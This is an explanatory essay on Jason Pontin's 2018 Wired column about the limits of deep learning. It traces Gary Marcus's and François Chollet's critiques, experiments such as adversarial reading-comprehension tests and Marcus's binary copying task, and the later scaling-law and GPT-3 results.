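# Jason Pontin's 2018 Wired column on the limits of deep learning, and what happened next

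## What the column said in February 2018

Deep learning is the method behind most recent artificial intelligence. Engineers build a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple calculating units, and train it by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units to reduce its errors. By February 2018, ordinary smartphones already used deep learning to recognise speech. That month, the American magazine Wired published a column by Jason Pontin about the method's limits. Pontin called deep learning greedy, brittle, opaque and shallow, and reported the psychologist Gary Marcus's worry that AI was rushing toward a wall.

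Pontin came to the subject as a journalist. He joined MIT Technology Review, the university's magazine on emerging technology, as editor in chief in 2004, became its chief executive and publisher in 2005, and left in June 2017, according to the magazine's press release *Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau Takes on Role of CEO and Publisher* (2017). Before that he had edited Red Herring, a business magazine of the dot-com boom, according to Flagship Pioneering's biography of him, *Jason Pontin*. When the column came out, he was a senior partner at Flagship, a Boston firm that creates and funds companies in health, food and sustainability. He was used to judging claims about new technology, but he had not built neural networks himself, and he relied on people who worked in or near the field for the technical case.

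Fudzilla's *AI is still half baked* (2018), a short news item of 9 February, summarises the column but mixes in a good deal of opinion, some of it bolder than anything it attributes to Pontin. The claim that natural language is "beyond deep learning" and the forecast that machine translation would stay far behind a competent human translator "for decades" both appear before Pontin is named. They are Fudzilla's rather than Pontin's, as is a joke about drivers in Rome and Sofia. The item closes by suggesting, without attribution, that people may have a better learning algorithm in their heads than any that engineers have devised for machines.

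### How deep learning worked at the time

A program that tries to name the animal in a photograph by comparing pixels will group the wrong pictures together. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three pioneers of deep learning, use the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very different pixels, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position, on similar backgrounds, may have similar ones. For decades, experts dealt with this by writing procedures by hand to turn raw pixels into something more useful.

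A deep network builds its own features in layers. The picture enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Units in the first layer typically respond to edges at particular angles, units in the second to small arrangements of edges, and units further up to parts of objects and then to whole objects. The final layer produces a score for each category. For their picture of a Samoyed, LeCun and colleagues give scores of 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon", 2.7 for "Pomeranian" and 0.4 for "white wolf". "Deep" refers only to the number of layers, which *Explained*, an April 2017 introduction from MIT News, put at 10, 15 or even 50.

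Each unit does a small sum. It multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds the products:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Under the most popular rule at the time, the unit then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.3, z is 0.7, so the unit outputs 0.7. If the second weight is −1.2 instead, z is −0.2 and the unit outputs 0. Once an engineer has fixed the wiring, how well the network works depends entirely on numbers like these weights.

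The weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. In 2018 the usual way to correct the weights was supervised learning, in which the computer learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. It runs a labelled picture through the layers and compares its scores with the target scores. One simple measure of the error is E = ½(y − t)², where y is the score and t is the target. If the Samoyed score is 7 and the target is 10, the error is 4.5. The slope of the error is y − t, or −3, so a tiny rise in the score reduces the error by about three times that amount.

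The harder task is working out which of several million weights to change. Engineers use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the top layer downward. The computer first calculates how the error responds to a unit's total input. It then multiplies that quantity by the number that travelled along each connection into the unit, which gives the error's response to that connection's weight. A connection that carried 0 for this picture therefore gets no correction. The computer passes the same quantities back through the weights to find the responses for the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this process over many small batches of pictures until the average error stops falling, and the engineers measure the result on a test set of pictures that they kept out of the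 training.

None of the mathematics was new. An article in MIT Technology Review (2017), published a few months after Pontin left the magazine, traced nearly every AI advance to a breakthrough "that's three decades old" and warned that keeping up the pace would mean confronting serious limitations. Data and computing power had changed far more than the method. According to Marcus (2018), whose critical paper *Deep Learning* came out a month before Pontin's column, the image network that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million weights and trained on roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories.

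### The four charges

Pontin began by arguing that deep learning's advances "are the product of pattern recognition" and that "almost all the interesting problems in cognition aren't classification problems at all", as quoted by Fudzilla. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because many problems can be framed as classification. A network can classify by picking among dog breeds, words or places on a Go board, as Marcus himself acknowledged. Whether the "interesting problems" lie outside the method therefore depends a good deal on what an engineer lets the categories represent.

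The four adjectives are more specific, and each of them fits some part of the training procedure.

According to Fudzilla, the column called deep learning *greedy* because its systems "demand broad sets of training data". A network whose weights start at random needs many examples because each picture changes each weight only slightly. LeCun and colleagues wrote that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of weights and hundreds of millions of labelled examples. The examples also need to be varied, since a million photographs of Samoyeds on snow would do little to help a network recognise one on a carpet. Under supervised learning, somebody also has to label the examples, so the criticism concerns human labour as much as storage.

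Pontin called deep learning *brittle* because a network given a transfer test, which presents it with situations unlike those in its training, "cannot contextualise the situation and frequently breaks". A transfer test differs from an ordinary test set, whose pictures are new to the network but usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, with the same sorts of subject, lighting and framing. A network can score highly on the test set and still collapse on a transfer test, because training has reduced its error only on one kind of picture. The charge is therefore consistent with the record scores that deep learning was setting at the time. It leaves open how different a situation must be before a failure counts against the system, and how often networks break.

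By *opaque* Pontin meant that nobody can read a neural network the way a programmer reads code. Programmers can debug the formal code of a traditional program, but a network's parameters (its weights) have meaning only by their place in what Fudzilla calls a "mathematical geography". A quantity in an ordinary program might be named "last_character_typed", while in a network, as Marcus explains, developers can identify it only as something like the activity of a certain node in a certain layer. This is why neural networks are called "black boxes". Pontin concluded that people cannot explain the outputs, and that this raises doubts about the systems' reliability and biases.

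That conclusion was a little too strong even in 2018. MIT News agreed that inspecting individual weights will not reveal which features of an image a recogniser relies on, but also reported that computer scientists had begun to find ways to work out the strategies networks use. The weights of the systems Pontin was describing were plainly unreadable as they stood, but the claim that the outputs were beyond explanation was a judgement about a young field of research.

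Pontin used the last adjective, *shallow*, to mean that engineers program these systems with little innate knowledge and that the systems have no common sense about the world or human psychology. He was not referring to the number of layers. Starting with little knowledge is a feature of the design, and its advocates thought it a good one. LeCun and colleagues expected many more successes because deep learning "requires very little engineering by hand" and so can easily take advantage of more data and computation. Lacking common sense is a fault in the finished system, but Pontin wrote as though any system that starts with almost no knowledge must have it. That may have been a fair description of the networks of 2018, but it does not follow from the design alone, because a system could in principle learn from its data what nobody built into it.

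The charges of greed and shallowness also concern the same design choice, because the less knowledge an engineer builds in, the more the examples have to supply. An engineer could address the greed by building in more knowledge, as Marcus wished, or by finding a source of examples that needs no human labelling. Pontin's four words give no reason to prefer either course. He used them again for the title of a 2019 interview, Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*.

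### More layers, more data, more miles

Pontin also addressed the argument that bigger networks would fix all four problems. He cited François Chollet, a Google researcher who created Keras, a widely used software library for neural networks. Chollet called it naive to suppose that a network with 100 times more layers and 1,000 times more data could match every human ability, and said the idea was "just not true".

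Chollet had given his reasons in May 2017 in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the Keras blog. He describes each layer as a simple geometric transformation that moves points in a space of many dimensions, and compares the whole network to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper with many small movements. Training finds a smooth mapping from inputs to outputs, provided that one exists and the examples cover it densely. Chollet argues that most computer programs are not smooth transformations of this sort. More layers and more data would "only superficially palliate" the problem, because they do not change the limits on what the models can represent.

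Chollet illustrates the need for dense examples with a moon landing. A deep network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to find the right launch settings for a rocket. People worked out the physics, so they could get there in one or a few attempts. Chollet calls this human ability to adapt to never-before-seen situations with very little new data "extreme generalization". He contrasts it with the "local generalization" of networks, which have to stay close to their past data.

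Chollet's Keras post is easier to refute than the remark in the column because it names specific abilities. The remark was only that a much larger network could not do everything a person can, and a sceptic could keep saying so despite great progress, as long as some human ability was still missing. In the post, Chollet wrote that even with millions of product descriptions paired with the matching source code, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and generate the code. He said programming, the scientific method and long-term planning were out of reach for deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw ...". His only reservation was that he meant the techniques then current.

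The column also cited Pedro Domingos, a professor of computer science at the University of Washington, on brittleness. A self-driving car could drive millions of miles, he said, but it will eventually encounter something new for which it has no experience. This is hard to dispute, but it is equally true of human drivers. It counts against deep learning only if the car handles new situations worse than a person would, and often enough to matter. As Fudzilla relays it, the remark includes no failure rate and no comparison with people.

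### Three claims in one argument

Pontin's column makes three claims without separating them, though each needs different evidence. The first is that the systems of early 2018 had the four faults. The second is that scaling alone, meaning larger models with more training data and computing power, would not fix them. The third is a worry that Fudzilla attributes to Marcus, that without new approaches AI was heading for a wall, beyond which lay every problem too hard for pattern recognition.

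Only experiments on systems from that period can settle whether they had the faults Pontin described. Researchers can alter a picture or a game slightly, run a trained network on it and count the failures. If later systems, including those of 2026, turn out to be robust, the faults were temporary, but that would not make his description of the earlier systems wrong.

The claim about scaling is conditional, and a clean test of it would hold the method fixed while making everything bigger. Companies usually change the training method, the kind of data and the design of the network along with the size, which makes it hard to say how much of an improvement came from size. The answer also depends heavily on what "cure" means. A larger network might fail less often on unfamiliar pictures but still fail in ways that no person would, and each side could take that result as support. Chollet's figures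 of 100 and 1,000 are better read as a way of saying "very much bigger" than as a specification for the experiment.

The claim about the wall is the hardest to test. Fudzilla's account gives no date for it and no measure of progress that would show whether the field had hit it. Marcus was more guarded in his paper, writing that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". Taken literally, the column's version is close to a truism, since pattern recognition will not solve the problems that pattern recognition cannot solve. It has content because it suggests that those problems are many and important, and that progress would slow noticeably when researchers reached them. But the claim includes the qualification "without new approaches", so if progress continued, Marcus could answer that somebody had found a new approach. The dispute would then be about whether a given change in method was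 new enough to count.

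## The evidence and arguments behind the column

Much of the column's technical case follows the paper that Marcus put online on 2 January 2018. Marcus opened by asking whether deep learning was approaching a wall, relied on "transfer tests", and wrote of the "geography" of a network's parameters. All three appear in Fudzilla's account of the column. But Marcus listed ten limits, which correspond only roughly to Pontin's four adjectives.

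| Limit in Marcus's paper | Closest charge in the column |
|---|---|
| Data hungry | Greedy |
| Shallow, with little capacity for transfer | Brittle |
| No natural way to handle hierarchy, such as a clause inside a clause | None |
| Struggles with inferences that go beyond the text | Shallow |
| Not transparent enough | Opaque |
| Poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Shallow |
| Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Shallow |
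| Presumes a largely stable world | Brittle |
| Easy to fool, so its answers are often untrustworthy | Brittle |
| Difficult to engineer with | Brittle and opaque |

Nine of Marcus's ten headings include the words "thus far", as in "Deep learning thus far is data hungry". Pontin drops that qualification when he calls deep learning "greedy", which makes a limitation that may be temporary sound permanent.

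Pontin called deep learning brittle, but Marcus used that word for symbolic AI, meaning programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules, which he said had "often proven to be brittle" on their own. Pontin did have a precedent in Chollet's Keras post, which refers to the brittleness of deep networks. Marcus and Pontin also used "shallow" differently. Marcus meant that networks pick up superficial patterns, and his evidence was that they fail transfer tests, which Pontin counted as brittleness. Pontin meant that networks lack innate knowledge and common sense, which Marcus discussed under other headings. Anyone reading the two together could easily count one failed transfer test twice, as evidence of both brittleness and shallowness.

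Marcus's evidence that deep learning needs large amounts of data was mostly about people. Someone who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21 can immediately tell whether they have one. Marcus also cited his own experiment with seven-month-old infants, which *Relations between Variables* (Marcus 2003) describes in more detail. The infants listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with one pattern, such as "ga na ga". They then heard sentences made of entirely new words, some in the same pattern ("wo fe wo") and some in a different one ("wo fe fe"), and paid attention longer to those with the different pattern. They had apparently learned the pattern as well as the words. The result is impressive, but the infants had already heard people talk for seven months, while a new network starts from random weights.

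Translation is a more practical example. Pontin's guest explained in the later Flagship Pioneering interview that engineers could train a system on the Canadian parliament's parallel records to translate between English and French. The same technique fails for English and Swahili if nobody has a comparable database.

### Breakout and the Super Bowl

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The AI company DeepMind had trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. A widely shared video described the network as realising that the best technique was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that the network did not understand what a tunnel or a wall was, and had only learned what to do in particular, heavily practised situations.

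Pontin's evidence came from *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company Vicarious. The researchers trained A3C, a more efficient successor to DeepMind's original system, on 200,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, then tested it on altered versions of the game without further training. When they raised the paddle by a few pixels, A3C averaged 0.6 points per game from the screen image alone and 11.1 when it also received information about the objects. When they put a wall across the middle of the screen, it averaged 9.6 from the image alone and 8.0 with the object information. Vicarious's own system, which learns explicit rules of cause and effect about objects, averaged 41.4 with the raised paddle and 35.2 with the wall.

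These are large differences, but Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the ordinary game, so their figures don't show how far its play fell. The results also varied enormously from game to game, with a standard deviation of 20 around the average of 0.6. Vicarious was also comparing a general-purpose agent with its own system, which needs separate vision software to pick out the objects. Marcus acknowledged in a footnote that the Vicarious system apparently lacked the DeepMind system's ability to learn many different games. The experiment shows that A3C played the altered games badly after this much training, but it is weaker evidence that the agent had mastered Breakout and then lost the skill when the paddle moved.

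The reading experiment that Marcus cited is stronger. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen published systems on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where the answer is always a phrase in the paragraph. Their program changed some of the words in a question and combined it with a false answer to make a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and the researchers added the statement to the end of the paragraph. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly answered "John Elway". After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered "Jeff Dean".

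The sixteen systems' average F1 score fell from 75% to 36%. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the right one. The 36% is a worst case, because the researchers had up to five sentences for each question and used whichever one lowered that system's score most. With one sentence chosen at random, the average was about 47%. People's scores fell from 93% to 80% in the worst case, and only to 89% with the random sentence.

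Marcus presented this as a result about neural networks, but one of the sixteen systems was a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. Its score fell from 50% to 23%, a slightly larger proportional drop than the average. The problem may therefore lie partly in the training examples. Both a simple method and a deep network could learn from them to match the words of the question, which was usually enough to find the answer.

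More data did not obviously help. Jia and Liang retrained one of the networks on paragraphs that already contained distracting sentences, and its score on the original attack rose from 35% to 70%. But when they moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained network scored 39%, compared with 34% before retraining. It seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and a few stock answers. Marcus's paper does not mention this result, but it is good evidence that extra examples correct specific errors without fixing the underlying problem, although it comes from one network and one kind of extra data. Later systems did improve. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) gives a score of 71% for a newer model on the version with one random sentence, though even that model got fewer than half of the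 truly distracting examples exactly right.

### Why the last digit never changes

Marcus traced many of these failures to a problem he had found in a much older and simpler experiment. In 1997 he trained small networks to copy numbers, or f(x) = x, and he published the work in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998). The networks received the numbers in binary, where 14 is 1110 and 15 is 1111, and Marcus trained them only on even numbers. They learned to copy even numbers, including ones they had never seen, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, a network would return 14. Adding more units or layers did not help.

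A binary even number always ends in 0. The last input digit was therefore 0 throughout the training, and so was the last digit of the right answer. A network with no middle layer is enough to show what goes wrong. It calculates its last output digit, y, as a weighted sum of the four input digits:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

After each example, training changes each weight by a small amount:

change in wᵢ = 0.1 × (t − y) × xᵢ

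Here t is the right answer for the last digit and 0.1 is the size of the step. Suppose w₃ starts at 0.2, w₄ starts at 0.1 and the other two weights start at 0. The input is the number 2, or 0010 in binary. The output y is 0.2 and the right answer is 0, so w₃ changes by 0.1 × (−0.2) × 1, or −0.02, and falls to 0.18. w₄ changes by 0.1 × (−0.2) × 0, or 0, so it stays at 0.1.

Further examples push w₁, w₂ and w₃ towards 0, because the last digit should be 0 whatever the other digits are. But w₄ stays at 0.1, because each correction to it is multiplied by x₄, which is 0 in every example. To copy the last digit, the network would need a w₄ of 1. Given 1111, it calculates 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.1, which rounds to 0, so it returns 1110.

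The network has learned to copy the other three digits, but it does so with other weights, which do not appear in the equation for the last digit. A middle layer lets the outputs influence one another a little during training, but each output digit still has its own final set of weights, and the last digit's set has been trained only to produce 0.

Marcus tested whether a network could copy numbers ending in 1 if it had seen a final 1 only in a different task. He trained one network on two tasks, with an extra input to switch between them. He trained it to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1, but to copy only those that ended in 0. The network still could not copy 1111.

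Marcus accepted that 1110 is a mathematically reasonable answer, because nothing in the training data suggests that the last digit can ever be 1. People answer 1111 because they assume that all the columns follow the same rule. *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) reports that many readers ridiculed the task that year, but treats it as an example of a problem found throughout machine learning. The paper also relays a reply from Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and former chair of NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Dietterich argued that no method really extrapolates beyond its data, and that a method that appears to do so is using a representation in which the new case looks the same as the old ones.

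Dietterich had already complained in a tweet on 4 January, reproduced by The Next Web, that Marcus barely addressed deep learning's achievements. He added that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings", according to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). His example was machine translation, in which a network reads a sentence, stores a representation of it and generates a sentence in the other language. He said this worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. Marcus had acknowledged in his paper that networks are known for forming their own representations. The two men disagreed about whether those representations would be abstract enough, and translation was a much more demanding test of that than copying four digits.

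Later experiments on the copying task partly supported each side. Mitchell and colleagues found four changes that allowed a simple network to copy odd numbers almost perfectly. One was to swap the codes so that 0 stood for the digit 1 and vice versa, which they called a cheap hack. A better one was convolution, a standard technique in image recognition that uses the same weights at every position, so whatever the network learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) compared an ordinary network with a convolutional one 100 times, using five-digit numbers. The ordinary network copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, and the convolutional network copied all of them correctly.

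Marcus had already conceded that convolution solves this kind of problem, though he said the solution was not general. The experiments show that some neural networks can copy an unfamiliar digit. But they also support his view that structure matters, because the engineers decided that every position should follow the same rule.

The same thing happens with language. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Mitchell and colleagues tested a network that recognised 86% of contradictions, but only 78% when they reversed the order of the sentences. When they built the symmetry into the network, it recognised about 85% in either order.

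### Learning structure or building it in

Marcus made the general case for built-in structure in a companion paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He described cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

The letters stand for innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience.

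Marcus's test case was a family of DeepMind programs that learned to play Go, and later chess and the Japanese game shogi, at a superhuman level by playing against themselves. DeepMind wrote that one of these programs, AlphaGo Zero, had started "tabula rasa", but Marcus pointed out that the programmers had built in the rules, the board's layout, convolution, and a tree search that tries out sequences of moves and countermoves. For Go, they also included a procedure that exploits the board's symmetry under rotation and reflection. They left it out for chess, where it would presumably have hurt performance.

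This argument works well against the phrase "tabula rasa" but is weaker as a case that AI in general needs more innate structure. DeepMind's earlier Atari system had much less built in, and Marcus suspected that it would have failed at Go, but he had no experiment to show this. He admitted that his positive case was the weaker half of the paper, and that he knew of no systematic search for the innate knowledge that would help most across different tasks. At a debate in New York in October 2017, he had proposed ten candidates, including causality, representations of objects and a capacity to weigh costs and benefits. LeCun, his opponent, argued that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus answered in the paper by quoting LeCun's 1989 work on convolution, which described it as generally accepted that good generalisation requires some built-in knowledge of the task.

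Marcus also classified these game-playing programs as hybrids of deep learning and symbolic AI because they used tree search, and he therefore considered them close to what he had been recommending. If adding a search procedure to a neural network is enough to make it a hybrid, Marcus could credit many future successes of deep learning to his own approach.

Chollet also favoured combining deep learning with conventional programs. *Understanding The Limits Of Deep Learning* (Yao, 2017) reports a conference talk in which Chollet called abstraction and reasoning the most important problem in AI. In the DeepMath project, he and his colleagues used deep learning to guess which known results might be useful in a mathematical proof, while a conventional program carried out the search. He thought of the network as a substitute for a mathematician's intuition, but still expected the reasoning to come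 from something else.

Marcus opened his paper with another of Chollet's remarks. In December 2017 Chollet had said that for most problems that deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". None of the column's other sources came closer to saying that a slowdown had already begun, but Chollet gave no figures, and he was talking about problems where deep learning had already succeeded. Progress on a task slows when few errors remain, so it could have slowed in speech recognition for that reason alone, even if deep learning was about to improve rapidly on other tasks.

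The column's experts were also not independent of one another. Marcus thanked Chollet for comments on the first paper and Domingos for comments on the second. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the three had reached the same view separately.

### Marcus's remedies and LeCun's reply

Marcus did not want to abandon deep learning. He compared it to a power screwdriver, a good tool for some jobs in a workshop that also needs hammers and pliers. Some readers missed this, and he later complained in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, published in Nautilus, that LeCun had repeatedly misrepresented him. But Marcus had been less careful himself in September 2017, when he tweeted that "Deep Learning is not enough, and we need to start over".

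The paper recommends four directions for research, including unsupervised learning, which does without human labels. Another is to combine neural networks, which are good at perception, with symbolic systems, which are good at inference. An equation such as f = ma works for any numbers, even ones nobody has tried, and Marcus wanted AI systems to generalize in the same way. He also suggested borrowing ideas from psychology, particularly from research on what infants know about objects and space.

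Finally, he asked for harder tests that, unlike the idea of a wall, came with a definition of success. A system might have to watch any video and answer open-ended questions about it, or use what it learned from one shooting game to play a different one better. A robot might have to assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions.

In January, before the column came out, LeCun replied to Pontin and Marcus, suggesting that Marcus might have confused deep learning with supervised learning. He also said that Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations, according to Synced.

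The accusation of confusion is unfair to the paper. Marcus wrote that deep learning and unsupervised learning were "not in logical opposition", and he described an approach that LeCun himself advocated, now called self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from video by predicting the next frame. The next frame serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Marcus thought the approach was useful, but expected the resulting systems to still need a lot of data and lack explicit variables. He did not think it brought open-ended inference or interpretability any closer.

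LeCun still had a point. Several of the ten limits are most convincing if training means showing a network labelled examples from a fixed list of categories. Marcus argued that no training set would show how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. That is plausible if somebody has to prepare a training set for the purpose, but much less obvious if a network can learn from any existing text or video, since some of it may well be about bicycles.

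The word "greedy" covers two separate needs, one for labels and one for data. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Marcus cited as a fellow doubter, was worried about labels. He told an interviewer in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation because it depends on labelled data. Self-supervised learning removes that dependence but still needs just as much data, as Marcus said it would. However, unlabelled text is plentiful and easy to collect, and Marcus had no experiment to show how much a network could learn from a very large amount of it.

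## The response, and the growth of language models, 2018 to 2024

Pontin's column drew very little direct comment. Fudzilla relayed it approvingly, and LeCun had objected to Pontin and Marcus the month before it appeared. No researcher seems to have published a detailed rebuttal or defence of the column.

Plenty of similar writing appeared in 2018, but it drew on Marcus's paper rather than on the Wired column. In Bloomberg View's *Artificial Intelligence Research Might Have Hit a Wall*, the physicist Mark Buchanan cited Marcus and Chollet to argue that progress was slowing. In September the blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger discussed four of Marcus's ten limits. A New York Times report, which the Las Vegas Sun (2018) carried in June, quoted Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley saying of deep learning that "there is no real intelligence there". It also reported that the doubters had funding. The Allen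 Institute for Artificial Intelligence had announced $125 million over three years, largely for research on common sense, and the Pentagon's research agency was proposing a programme of about $60 million on the same problem. None of the three pieces mentions Pontin.

In a 2019 online argument about when human-level AI might arrive, one participant cited seven of the ten limits on Marcus's list as reasons why a month of strategic action in the world would be much harder for deep learning than a game of Go. This participant, too, was drawing on Marcus, so the argument is not evidence that anyone was still reading Pontin's column.

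### The 2019 interview

Pontin returned to the subject in 2019, when he interviewed Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks for Flagship Pioneering. The two had recently founded a company, Robust.ai, to build "brains" for practical robots, so they had a commercial interest in the argument as well as a scientific one.

Pontin went through his four adjectives again, this time crediting "greedy" to Marcus. Brooks illustrated brittleness with a stop sign. A few pieces of tape in the right places could make a self-driving car's software read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, even though one sign is red and the other white. He explained that people still see red as red when the light changes, but a network trained on photographs has not learned to do this. He described deep learning systems as opaque because they cannot rationalise their thought processes as people can. This is a little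 generous to people, whose rationalisations may not be the real reasons for their decisions.

Brooks and Marcus each gave "shallow" another meaning. Brooks used it to warn that networks had grown from three layers in the 1980s to 100 or more, but that the added layers did not amount to deeper thought. Marcus meant that the systems learn which things occur together but not why.

Marcus made the boldest claim at the end. He said that no machine could understand a conversation like the one the three of them were having, and that the field had come no nearer to building one that could since 1959. He had just acknowledged some improvement in language understanding, such as Alexa's ability to handle basic requests, so he must have thought that this kind of progress did not lead towards understanding conversation. Brooks made a forecast that was easier to check. He said that these technologies do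 not get better by themselves, and that the next improvement would need a new concept of the kind that arrives every few decades.

Marcus also told Pontin that the basic idea of deep learning "is supervised learning". LeCun had complained about equating the two, and the description was already out of date for the most interesting work on language.

### Training on unlabelled text

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The actual next token serves as the right answer, and backpropagation adjusts the weights as it would for a labelled photograph. This is the self-supervised learning that LeCun had been advocating, and it turns any long piece of writing into thousands of training examples.

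OpenAI, a San Francisco company, applied this method to transformers, a type of network from 2017 in which each layer can draw directly on all the earlier tokens in the passage. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, and found that the two did equally well on tokens near the start of a passage, but that the LSTM did worse on later ones. So the progress that followed came from the design of the network as well as its size, although the transformer already existed when Pontin was writing.

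GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was a transformer with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI collected the model's training text from web pages linked on the forum Reddit, keeping only links with at least three points from other users. Nobody labelled the pages, but users' votes provided some quality control. An extended version of the collection held 20 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens.

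At first this reduced the need for labels but did not remove it. Engineers trained a model on plain text, then fine-tuned it by adjusting its weights on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of a particular task. The old complaints also continued for a while. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described deep learning systems as brittle and often opaque, but she also listed self-supervised transformers among the field's new causes for optimism.

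### A thousand times more data

Kaplan and colleagues wanted to know how a language model's error changes as it grows. Their measure of error, the loss, is the average over many tokens of

−ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.25 the loss is 1.39, if p is 0.5 it is 0.69, and a model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of 0.

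They trained one large model on subsets of the Reddit-linked text, stopping each time when the loss on separate test text no longer fell. The results fitted a simple formula, or scaling law:

L(D) = (Dc/D)^0.095

D is the number of tokens in the training data and Dc is a constant, about 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens. The formula puts a figure on half of Chollet's remark about 100 times more layers and 1,000 times more data. Multiplying D by 1,000 multiplies the loss by

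1/1,000^0.095 = 10^−0.285 ≈ 0.52

so the loss falls by about 48%. Going from 23 million tokens to 23 billion, for example, takes it from 4.03 to 2.09. In terms of probability, the model goes from giving the right token a typical chance of 1 in 56 to a chance of 1 in 8.

The researchers tested amounts of data spanning almost exactly a factor of 1,000, so the calculation doesn't take the formula far beyond what they tested. The result is still approximate. A second formula, which also accounts for model size, has an exponent of 0.103 and would make the fall 51%, but it fitted badly at the smallest amount of data.

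Both sides could find support in this curve. The loss keeps falling as long as the data grows, without hitting a wall, but each tenfold increase in data removes only about 20% of the remaining loss. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote of diminishing returns. They also found that two of their laws would eventually contradict each other. At roughly a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, within a factor of ten, the law for computing power starts to predict a lower loss than the law for data allows, so the laws would have to break down at or before that point.

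The other half of Chollet's remark was about layers, and layers turned out to matter surprisingly little. The number of weights in a standard transformer is roughly

N = 12 × layers × width²

where width is the number of values that each layer passes on for each token. At a fixed width, 100 times more layers means 100 times more weights, which would lower the loss by about 30% if there were enough data. Engineers can add the weights by widening the layers instead. A very wide model with only 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48.

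The first GPT, from 2018, had about 100 million weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in eight sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest had 1,400 times as many weights as the smallest (175 billion against 125 million) but only eight times as many layers (96 against 12). Training data has kept growing since. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights, a twenty-fifth as many as the largest GPT-3, on 4 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as GPT-3.

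Nobody ran Chollet's experiment as he had worded it. A large network in 2017 had 50 layers, so a hundred times as many would be 5,000, and GPT-3 had 96. Measured by weights, however, GPT-3 was nearly 3,000 times the size of the image network that had set off the boom in 2012. If Chollet only meant "very much bigger", OpenAI had met his condition within three years, and people could see what the result could do.

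### What GPT-3 could do

A language model's loss is an average over every token in the text, and most tokens are ordinary words, so the loss would hardly fall if a model suddenly learned arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

GPT-3 soon provided an example, because no one could have predicted from the loss alone which of two easy-sounding tasks it would learn. On three-digit addition, the version with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10% of the problems right and the version with 175 billion got 80%, although the scaling law for model size predicts that the loss should fall by only about 18% between the two. On the other task, recovering a word that had been spelled backwards, every version scored close to zero. One likely reason is that the model receives text as tokens rather than individual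 letters.

The way GPT-3 did these tasks was also new to most people. Brown and colleagues put between 10 and 100 worked examples in the prompt, followed by a new case, and let the model continue the text, without fine-tuning it or otherwise changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. One test shows it particularly well. The researchers inserted random punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. GPT-3 recovered 8% of the words with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. It seems to have been learning the task from the prompt, although the researchers could not rule out that something similar had appeared in its training data.

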